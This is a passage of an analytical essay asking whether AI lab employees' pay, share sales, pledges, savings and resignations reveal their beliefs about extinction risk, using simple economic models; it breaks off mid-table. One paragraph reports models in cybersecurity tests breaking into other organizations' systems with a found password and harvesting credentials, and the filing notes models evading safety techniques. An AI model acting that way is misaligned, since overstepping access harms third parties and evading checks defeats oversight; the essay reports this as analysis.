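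Those offers went to a few stars, but ordinary pay has also grown very large. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. The clearest figure for an Anthropic executive comes from a trading report filed by its finance chief, Krishna Rao: Rao (2026), *SEC Form 4*. His option, which began to vest in 2025, originally let him buy 14 million shares at about $1.30 each. At the $83 offer price, the full option was worth about $1.1 billion. By comparison, Dario Amodei's 2025 pay was $18 million, mostly in stock, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*. His shares are worth around a thousand times that.

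Pay on this scale weakens the argument from staying, because it would keep many frightened people at their desks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of calm researchers would stay for another year. At an ordinary salary, perhaps 60% of badly frightened ones would stay too:

likelihood ratio for calm = 95% ÷ 60% ≈ 1.6

At several million dollars a year, perhaps 90% of the frightened would stay:

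likelihood ratio for calm = 95% ÷ 90% ≈ 1.06

At the higher pay an outsider learns almost nothing from the fact that someone stayed.

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that people stop needing more money at some point. The average Anthropic employee held about $44 million of equity at the listing, and someone who has sold even a tenth of that can afford to leave. Some researchers also turned down huge offers from Meta. But the best-known refusals came from people who preferred to build AI somewhere else, and hardly any of them left the field out of fear.

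Anthropic employees will be able to sell far more of their shares next year, when the lock-up eases after the company reports its 2026 results. This may be a rough test of whether money has kept frightened employees from leaving. If it has, more of them should leave in the following months. But newly rich employees leave after lock-ups in every industry, so the number of departures alone will be weak evidence. It will be more useful to know whether they retire quietly, start AI companies or go to work on safety elsewhere.

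### What employees did when they could sell

Tender offers let outsiders partly observe whether employees choose to sell or keep their shares. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors including SoftBank and Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, so they sold about 64% of the amount allowed. CNBC reported that people inside the company took the shortfall as a vote of confidence.

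Employees also offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy in Anthropic's tender offer, which was planned in February 2026 and ended in early April. Several investors received less than they had asked for, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view. The employees had buyers at a known price, but chose to keep much of their wealth in a company whose own leaders warn of catastrophe. People who expected the world to end within a few years would presumably have sold more shares and spent the money.

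Hope of a higher share price explains why employees held their shares at least as well as a lack of fear does. The tender valued Anthropic at $350 billion or more, and in November the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. The share price rose by less than the valuation because Anthropic had issued new shares in the meantime, but waiting still paid very well. An employee who saw a listing coming had a strong reason to hold for a few months, whatever she thought about the next decade. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still thinks they will probably be alive to use the money.

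Employees have also sold many shares. According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June. The sellers may only have been spreading their savings, so selling doesn't show how afraid employees are, and neither does holding.

### What executives have sold since the listing

Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, while protesters outside called for a freeze on AI (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The first public trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and Anthropic was briefly a $2 trillion company (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Since then, the company's top executives have had to disclose their trades.

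Each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggested that they had seen "the writing on the wall", though he granted that nobody can determine their motives. The timing counts against his reading, because the founders could not have been reacting to a fall in the share price that came after they agreed to sell. They had agreed to the sales before the listing, and the prospectus set them out, according to *Anthropic破发背后* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

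The founders kept more than 98% of their shares, but this is weaker evidence of confidence than it seems, because their lock-up bars them from selling most of those shares for up to a year. They may have had some say in the lock-up, since the company had considered longer lock-ups than usual before it listed, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

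The wish to stay in charge doesn't explain why Anthropic's founders hold so much stock, either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, owned by a company the founders control, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Because those votes don't depend on the founders' ordinary stock, a founder who feared the technology and wanted to steer it could have asked to sell much more and kept that influence. This slightly supports the view that the fear is overstated, although a large sale by a founder would have alarmed the investors whose money the company wanted.

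Rao's trade on November 27 is more like a free choice. The finance chief bought 830,000 shares under his option, about 5% of the shares and options listed on his form, and sold them the same day at $90 to $92, for about $75 million. Novaknown reported that a director, Chris Liddell, had bought $5 million of shares at the offer price a week earlier. Rao had most of a very large fortune in one stock, and Liddell presumably thought the shares were a good investment, so the two trades don't show that Rao fears extinction and Liddell doesn't.

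Outsiders would learn more from the trades of the researchers who build and test the models, but those trades are not public. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and MarketWatch notes that there is no way to know how many of those shares employees had sold.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is the document that a company must give to people who buy its shares. It ought to be a good place to check for exaggeration, because the US Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue a company whose registration statement misstates or omits an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If talk of catastrophe were only for show, an outsider might expect Anthropic to have left it out of its filing of October 26.

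It didn't disappear, as a comparison with what the company's staff had said in September shows.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What its staff said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"; people "within our organization" share the concern | Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade |
| Alignment | Models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" | Marks said developers only have methods that nudge AIs toward better behavior |
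| Pace | AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months |
| Slowing down | Apart from outside evaluators, the whole industry would have to act | Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November added a 14-day wait for Anthropic alone |

The wording on extinction and alignment comes from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and the wording on pace comes from Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz summarized the company's position on slowing down.

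The two columns agree more on the dangers than on how to describe them. Hubinger wrote about people dying, while Anthropic's filing mostly describes the same events as things that "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus written for the public. The length of 69,800 words is unusual, since Meta used 15,600 when it listed, according to Mills.

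The filing is a poor test of whether executives are sincere about the risk, because the law mostly punishes companies for understating dangers. Shareholders can sue over a danger that the company hid, but they would struggle to show that they lost money because it warned them too much. Lawyers therefore add warnings freely, and a sentence saying that AI "could" pose existential risks would probably stay in the filing whether the executives put the chance at 25% or at one in a million.

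Reports of past events are better evidence, because they could be plainly false. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The break-ins happened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labs invent their dangers, but Anthropic's account of them is calmer than the September posts.

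Skeptics can draw more support from the business plan. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had signed the July statement, which named AI that automates AI research as the route by which people might lose control. Three months later, his company was asking investors to fund that work. A skeptic would say that nobody who believed the statement could sign the prospectus. Amodei answers that the company is in a race and that its rivals would do the same work with less care. He may be sincere, but an unworried executive would say the same thing, so an outsider can't use his answer to tell whether he is worried.

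### What the donation pledges change

The argument from shares assumes people hold them to get rich, but some of Anthropic's largest shareholders say they will give most of the money away. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

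If Amodei keeps the pledge, his personal financial motive would be weaker, but he still would not be disinterested. His shares were worth about $19.5 billion a few days after the listing, and he would keep about $3.9 billion of that. Each one-dollar rise in the share price would make him about $48 million richer after his donations, instead of $239 million. He would still be one of the richest people in the world.

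The pledge also gives him a different reason to hold. Someone who wants to fund AI safety research, or vaccines, has more to give if the shares rise. Matching strengthens that motive for employees. In its 2023 job advertisements, Anthropic offered to match donations of equity three to one, on up to half of an employee's grant. In later advertisements, it offered one to one on up to a quarter. Under the earlier terms, an employee who donated shares worth $1 million could send $4 million to charity. If she sold the shares first, she would pay tax on the gain and lose the match. So the obvious course for her is to hold the shares until she donates them, whether or not she thinks AI is safe.

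However, a promise to donate later is weak evidence of generosity. An ordinary pledge to give away 80% has no legal force. The person who makes it gains a good reputation at once and pays years later, if at all, and a founder who never meant to pay could make the same promise. A completed gift is much better evidence. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing listed Amodei with 245 million shares, including 4.6 million in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which a donor can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. Those 4.6 million shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price, but they are under 2% of the total. He may have given in other ways that the ownership table doesn't show.

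Someone who fears a disaster within a year should want money for prevention now much more than in 2035. The lock-up explains why the founders can't sell most of their shares today, but they chose to build their wealth in a form they couldn't spend quickly. If each founder put most of their $280 million into safety work over the next year, that would be better evidence of fear than the 80% pledge. If they leave it in an investment account, people who think the fear is overstated will have a fair point.

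### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. Customers who believe the product is dangerous have more reason to value a careful supplier.

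The claim could be true even if nobody is lying. Founders who sincerely fear AI attract press coverage, employees who share the fear and customers who want a cautious supplier. Their companies may then grow faster than those of calmer rivals, leaving the industry full of frightened executives whose fear has helped their business. Anthropic's share sale fits this account. After the company published its risk factors, investors still ordered about six times as many shares as it offered, according to Novaknown.

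Anthropic worded the warnings in its prospectus more mildly than its staff had worded theirs in September. If warnings raised the share price, the company would have had reason to make those in the prospectus as vivid as possible. The milder wording suggests its executives and bankers thought too much talk of extinction would hurt the sale.

Warnings also create problems for a company that advertising normally avoids. If a company writes that its product may cause a catastrophe, future plaintiffs can use the statement as evidence that it knew of the risk. Anthropic told investors that such an event might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. It also told them that a serious accident at any lab could bring sweeping regulation. The warnings made political enemies too, as the attack by Sacks shows.

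LeCun answers that the big labs want regulation because it would hurt smaller companies and developers who give their models away. Some rules would have that effect. But a lab that only wanted to keep competitors out could talk about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which frighten legislators enough for that purpose. It would gain little by adding that its own product might kill people, and it would risk legislators believing it and stopping the work altogether.

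The claim that the warnings are marketing is weakest for people who have nothing to sell. Kokotajlo and Coxon repeated the warnings after risking or giving up equity, though Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has spent his career mainly at a university and gives similar warnings. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to advertise then, because he did not co-found OpenAI until that December.

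The claim does explain why companies tolerate such talk and which versions of it they repeat. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders say they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". That sentence would fit in an advertisement, but no marketing department would have asked Hubinger to write his September post.

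## The view that the same behavior fits almost any belief about risk

Coxon and Hubinger both say that AI could kill everyone, yet Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. If people with the same fear make opposite choices, outsiders can't infer the fear from the choice. People who hold the third view think this is true of nearly everything insiders do. A career decision depends on what someone wants, what they earn and what they think would change if they left, as well as on their estimate of the danger, which is often a minor factor.

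A day or two before he resigned, Coxon contacted Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long studied how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, yet he advised Coxon to consider organizing his coworkers instead of quitting, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Soares now says he is glad that Coxon ignored him. If Coxon had taken the advice, outsiders would have counted him among the thousands who stayed.

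### Why bets can't reveal a belief about extinction

Economists often infer beliefs from bets. A woman who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this assumes that $100 is worth the same to her in either weather. When the value of money depends on what happens, which economists call state-dependent utility, bets don't reliably reveal beliefs.

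Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but dreads it so much that no winnings would matter to her if he did. She won't bet on him at any odds, so anyone who copies her bets will back the wrong candidate.

His main example goes back to a letter by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If she died, he would enjoy money half as much. His bets depend on probability multiplied by the value of money:

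weight on recovery = 1/2 × 1 = 1/2  
weight on death = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

An observer who assumes that he values money equally whether she recovers or dies will see that he gives recovery twice the weight of death, and conclude that he puts the chance of her death at one in three. If money would mean nothing to him after she died, he would give death no weight, and the observer would conclude that he thought her death impossible.

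Nobody can spend money after humanity is gone, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% will both refuse to pay a cent for a ticket that pays out if humanity dies. Someone who looked only at their bets would think both were certain that extinction won't happen.

Observing more choices doesn't solve the problem, because each choice reveals only probability multiplied by value. An observer can always raise one, lower the other and predict exactly the same behavior. Karni and Schmeidler found in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that when utility depends on the event, a person's preferences don't determine a single set of probabilities.

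Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs information beyond choices, such as what people say they would prefer in hypothetical situations. This is a problem for outsiders, who turned to behavior because they didn't trust what insiders say. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes avoiding the problem by using a related question in which the person has no stake. But the method requires her beliefs about that question under each possible outcome. Bets can't elicit those beliefs for an outcome in which everyone dies, because nobody would be left to pay her.

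### When to stay and when to leave

A simple model shows how little a career choice depends on the danger. Take a researcher who can work at a frontier lab or somewhere else, and let:

- **p** be the chance of catastrophe if she leaves
- **d** be her own effect, meaning how much she adds to that chance if she stays (below zero if her work makes AI safer)
- **L** be the money value she puts on survival
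- **w1** be what she earns at the lab, and **w0** what she would earn elsewhere

If a catastrophe happens, she gets nothing. Otherwise, she gets her life and her earnings. Her expected values are:

leaving = (1 − p)(L + w0)  
staying = (1 − p − d)(L + w1)

She stays if staying is worth more, which rearranges to:

d < (1 − p)(w1 − w0) ÷ (L + w1)

Suppose she would earn $5 million at the lab and $2 million elsewhere, and values her own survival at $10 million, a common figure in US economics. If p is 1%, the limit is 0.99 × 3 ÷ 15, or 0.198, so she will stay unless she thinks her own work adds almost 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If p is 50%, the limit is 10 percentage points. No single employee could plausibly add that much, so a researcher who cares only about herself stays in both cases.

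Most people care at least a little about others, so let B be the value she puts on everyone else's survival, and add it to L in the denominator. If B is $10 trillion, that is about $1,250 for each of the world's eight billion people. Valuing others that much doesn't take unusual altruism, but it changes the answer enormously.

| What she values | Largest own effect at which she stays, if p = 1% | If p = 50% |
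|---|---|---|
| Her own survival only | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| Everyone's survival, with B = $10 trillion | About 3 in 10 million | About 1.5 in 10 million |

Whether she is below the limit depends mostly on how she sees her own work. Suppose she thinks Anthropic as a whole adds 10 percentage points to the danger, and divides this equally among its roughly 5,300 employees with equity. Her share is about 190 in 10 million, so she should leave whether p is 1% or 50%. If she also thinks Anthropic would quickly replace her with someone 99% as good, her own effect is only about 1.9 in 10 million. This is in the narrow range where p matters, so she stays if p is 1% and leaves if it is 50%. If she thinks her work makes a catastrophe less likely, d is negative, and she stays at any p as long as the lab pays at least as well as the alternative.

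So when she stays, an outsider learns something about how she views her own effect, including whether she thinks it is good or bad, but little about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Raising her estimate of that chance from 1% to 50% only halves the limit, while an ordinary disagreement about how replaceable she is changes the estimate of her effect a hundredfold.

Accepting lower pay to do safety work also reveals little. Suppose a safety researcher gives up $1 million to stay at a lab. With B at $10 trillion, this makes sense if she thinks she lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 10 million. She must then believe the chance is at least that high, which hardly anyone disputes.

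Supporters of the previous view fairly object that p and d are connected. Someone who thinks AI is harmless must also think her own effect on the risk is close to zero, and will stay for the money. Frightened people may think they are helping, doing harm or making no difference, and some will leave. Staying is therefore a little more common among calm people, so it is weak evidence of calm. It would be stronger evidence if few frightened people thought they were helping, but the labs employ whole teams to make AI safer.

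### Different values

Two researchers can agree on how dangerous AI is and what effect their own work has, and still disagree on whether to build it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a society that can use AI to grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and asks how long it should continue. The answer depends mostly on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same (logarithmic utility), the society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

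Jones also found that even cautious people should accept much larger risks if AI would cure diseases and lengthen lives, because they would then be weighing lives against lives. A researcher whose mother has Alzheimer's might keep building AI despite thinking it has a real chance of killing everyone.

A few people in the field may not regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarizes an interview in which an observer of AI researchers says that a small group of them are indifferent to a future run by AIs or would prefer one. Such a person could expect humans to lose control and still come to work cheerfully.

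### Holding shares and selling them

Money is worthless after extinction whether it is in Anthropic stock or a bank account, so fear of extinction is a reason to sell shares only for someone who wants to spend the money sooner. The unsold shares that the previous view treated as evidence of calm are therefore also consistent with fear.

Suppose an employee can sell her shares for $1 million today and expects them to be worth $1.5 million in a year if there is no catastrophe. Let q be the chance of extinction within that year. If she would put the proceeds in the bank, she compares:

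keep the shares = (1 − q) × $1.5 million  
sell and save = (1 − q) × $1 million

The danger reduces the value of keeping and selling by the same proportion, so she keeps the shares at any q below 100%. If she would spend the money at once, before anything can go wrong, selling is worth the full $1 million, and she sells only if q is above one in three.

Hubinger's estimate was above 10% over a decade, and 10% works out to about 1% a year. At a 1% annual risk, an employee who wanted to sell her shares and spend the money would still keep them for another year if she expected them to rise by slightly more than 1%. Even if she greatly feared the following year, someone with $44 million of stock would also struggle to spend it all in one year.

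A frightened employee might also sell because a serious accident that killed few people could lead to strict regulation and sink the share price long before anything worse happened. But AI that is nearly good enough to take over the world would be extremely profitable for a while, and the shares might rise sharply. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who studied what financial markets imply about AI, point out that high share prices for AI companies can only reflect hopes that AI goes well. Shareholders collect nothing if everyone dies, so the price doesn't show how likely they think that is.

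### Danger money

Workers in dangerous jobs sometimes earn extra for the risk, so one might expect AI researchers to demand it too. Sherwin Rosen, who developed the modern theory of such pay differences, traced the idea to *The Wealth of Nations*, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. The idea is that wages adjust until the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs balance out. Kip Viscusi and other economists have used these pay differences to estimate how much money people will accept for a risk to their lives. If 10,000 roofers each take an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 a year, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. The value of L above is based on figures like this. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a similar value to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person.

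Estimates of extra pay for danger are uncertain even for roofers. Able workers tend to get jobs that are safer and better paid, which can hide any such pay. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, explains that economists reduced this problem by following the same workers over time, but then faced others because people choose when to change jobs and can't always move freely. The economists Peter Dorman and Les Boden go further and call such compensation a myth, according to Conversable Economist's *Do riskier jobs get correspondingly higher pay* (2021).

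For AI, the theory fails for a simpler reason. A miner who quits escapes the danger of the mine's roof falling on him, but an AI researcher who quits escapes only the risk that her own work added. She still faces the same danger as her neighbors who never worked on AI, and she has no reason to demand extra pay for a danger she can't escape by leaving. If her work adds 1.9 in 10 million to her own risk of death and she values her life at $10 million, fair compensation for that added risk is $1.90.

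The labs pay huge salaries because few people can do the job, not because the work is dangerous. But an outsider can't take the absence of extra pay for dangerous work as a sign that the work is safe. The labs may also have to pay more to hire people who would otherwise feel guilty about endangering everyone else, but nobody could easily separate that from what the labs pay for talent.

### The race argument

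Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that after Coxon's posts spread, many people asked why anyone would race to build a technology that its own makers think could destroy us. The usual answer is that if we stop, someone worse will build it. In the model, people who give this answer are claiming that d is close to zero, because the race goes on regardless, or below zero, because a careful lab takes the place of a careless one.

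Governments make the same argument about countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters," Axios reported.

A game between two labs shows when the argument works. Each lab can race or slow down. Suppose survival is worth 100 to each lab, and profit adds 10 if both labs do the same thing, 20 if the lab races alone and 2 if it slows down alone. A lab's payoff is this total times the chance of survival. The table compares two sets of invented beliefs about the danger.

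| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe, calmer labs | Payoff to lab A | Chance of catastrophe, frightened labs | Payoff to lab A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2% | 107.8 | 2% | 107.8 |
| A races, B slows down | 6% | 112.8 | 20% | 96.0 |
| A slows down, B races | 6% | 95.9 | 20% | 81.6 |
| Both race | 10% | 99.0 | 25% | 82.5 |

The calmer labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, since lab A does better by racing whatever lab B does. The frightened labs are in a stag hunt. Lab A would slow down if it could count on B to do the same, since 107.8 is more than 96.0. But if it expects B to race, it races too, because B has already created most of the danger and A would add only 5 points.

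Outsiders see two labs racing whether the labs' leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 25%, so they can't tell which estimate the leaders hold. The difference would show only if the labs had a trustworthy way to check on each other. Leaders who put the chance at 25% would then slow down willingly, while those who put it at 10% would still be tempted to cheat.

Critics reply that the race argument can excuse anything. Every lab can use it, including the most reckless one, but the labs can't all be more careful than their rivals. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. According to Axios, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate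 catastrophic risks. The argument also leaves out a lab's effect on its rivals. If a careful lab releases a better model and the others speed up to match it, the lab's overall effect may be harmful even if its own models never hurt anyone.

The critics are right that the argument is too convenient to be good evidence of what anyone believes. It can still be true, and it is more plausible for some people than for others. One engineer among thousands is replaceable, but a company that trains some of the world's best models is much less so, because its departure would remove money, computing power and a rival that the others feel they must beat. A chief executive who uses the argument therefore needs better evidence for it than an engineer does. It would help if the company said in advance what would make it stop, because a company using the argument only as an excuse would have no need to do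 so.

### Retirement savings, cigarettes and bets

Skeptics often say that people who are frightened should at least behave unusually in private. The LessWrong essay *You can't really bet on doom* recounts a conversation between the psychologist Paul Bloom and a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

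Some people do live as if they believed it. Soares has not paid into his 401(k), a US retirement account, for about a decade. Kokotajlo has said he has less money each year, according to a Business Insider report republished in Chinese as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). The same report describes Henry, a pseudonymous researcher at a small AI safety lab, who gives a third of his income to AI safety groups and planned to build a shelter against engineered diseases for less than $10,000, including three years of food.

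These cases are good evidence that the people in them are sincere, although Kokotajlo also gave up an OpenAI salary, which could itself have reduced his savings. But Soares and Henry don't work at frontier labs, and journalists look for unusual cases, so the stories show little about how the typical Anthropic engineer lives.

Opposite beliefs about AI can also lead people to stop saving, so an outsider can't tell from that behavior alone which belief someone holds. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk calls saving for retirement irrelevant because AI will make everyone rich. Soares stopped saving because he expects to be dead.

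Chow and colleagues explain why with a standard formula for interest rates after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive, g is economic growth, and σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. Fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth both raise the interest rate r, because both make people want to spend now. If σ is 1, a 10% yearly chance of extinction and a rise in growth from 2% to 12% each raise r by roughly 10 percentage points. At the end of 2022 the rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%, so they concluded that either investors expected neither outcome soon or the market was badly wrong. A high rate would not have shown which outcome investors expected.

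Smoking is just as ambiguous. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claimed that many AI researchers have taken it up to show their faith that AI will cure cancer. *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he gave no evidence. Even if he is right that they smoke, a researcher who expected to die in 2030 would have just as little reason to worry about lung cancer as one who expected a cure.

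Saving normally doesn't prove that someone is calm, either. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people estimate the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who puts the chance of a transformation at 20% would save $16,000 a year instead of $20,000, which no outsider would notice. A commenter on *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) made a similar point about extreme fear. Someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because if they survive, they have their whole life ahead of them.

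Across large groups, however, fear seems to reduce saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers allowed for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared 20 wealthy countries in the early 1980s. Where the share of people who expected a world war was 10 percent higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. That effect is suspiciously large and the sample is small, but the surveys of individuals also linked fear of war to less saving.

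It would be useful to know whether lab employees save less than equally rich people elsewhere in technology. One employee's pension would be weak evidence, and even a clear difference between the groups could come from hope about AI rather than fear of it.

Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction. Paying the frightened person first avoids that problem, but taking the money is still weak evidence of fear. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity is still here. That amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030, adjusted for inflation, and nothing on either loan if humanity is gone. The cheaper loan is better however frightened he is, because the danger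 cancels out, as it did with the shares. Taking the bet could show fear only if he had no cheaper way to get the money, and even then, plenty of people with no fear of AI pay more than 5.5% on their credit cards. The publicity alone might also have been worth the cost of the bet.

### What leaving at great cost still shows

Some acts are still informative under the third view. When an AI researcher gives up $3 million to leave, the model limits what her reasons could be. If she cared only about her own survival, she would have to think that she personally added at least 10 to 20 percentage points to the danger, which is absurd. So she probably cares about other people, doesn't want to be complicit, or badly wanted to leave anyway.

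If she left because she thought her work endangered others, the money she gave up also implies a rough minimum for how dangerous she thinks AI is. If she values everyone else's survival at $10 trillion, she would give up $3 million only if she thought her work added at least about 3 in 10 million to the chance that AI kills them. If she also thinks that 50,000 people do similar work and each adds the same risk, the total is at least about 1.5 percentage points. If she values other people's survival ten times as much, the minimum falls to about 0.15 points. The estimate therefore depends on her values, but someone who thought AI was harmless would not leave for this reason.

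People who fear a catastrophe also find it easier to give up a large sum. Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, so by his own estimate he had only a 30% chance of enjoying the $1.7 million he expected to lose. A colleague who thought the risk was low would have given up nearly the full value by refusing to sign. Kokotajlo's refusal was therefore less heroic than it looks, but it is better evidence of fear because frightened people are more likely to refuse.

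## The view that resignations tell us about companies, not the technology

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do much the same work. He seems to have decided that OpenAI was the wrong place to do his job, rather than that nobody should build such AI, since Anthropic was building it too.

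People who hold the fourth view think most protest resignations are like Leike's. Many of those who left already believed AI was dangerous when they joined, and some joined for that reason. An outsider who knew their history had already taken their fear into account. Working at the lab changed how much they trusted the people running it. Their resignations should therefore change an outsider's opinion of the company a good deal, but of AI very little.

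Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, is the best-known exception. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He had changed his mind about the technology, not his employer. If most departures were like Hinton's, the fourth view would be wrong.

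### What eight former employees said

On October 5, 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They had left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research, worried mainly about how painful the transition would be for workers. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) writes in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* that all of them had known about the risks from the start but had lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

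Kokotajlo's account of managers who agreed with him but then changed little fits that reading well. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a failing organization can complain or leave, and are more likely to leave once they lose hope that complaining will work. Other AI employees are still complaining; in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies.

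Jeff Wu lost faith in two labs. He spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his telling, OpenAI stressed AI's benefits and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the dangers but needed to believe that its competitors were wicked and that it therefore had to stay in the race. Both companies went on building more powerful models.

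Coxon fits the commentator's reading less well, because his resignation is evidence about both AI and his employer. When he started, his work felt like any other mathematical research, and he was content to leave the strategic questions to others. By the time he resigned, he had changed his mind about the technology and was frightened of the models he would soon be helping to train. A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year finally persuaded him to leave. He gathered from it that some people at the company no longer expected regulation or an international agreement to arrive in time.

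### The best-known departures by reason

Journalists often group together people who have resigned and warned about AI. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, listed Coxon with nine other such scientists. But in their own posts, letters and essays, people who resigned gave quite different reasons.

| Who left | Reason in their own text | What came next | Time at the lab and money at stake |
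|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI (May 2024) | A new project that mattered to him personally; he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI | Founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence | More than eight years; kept a financial interest in OpenAI |
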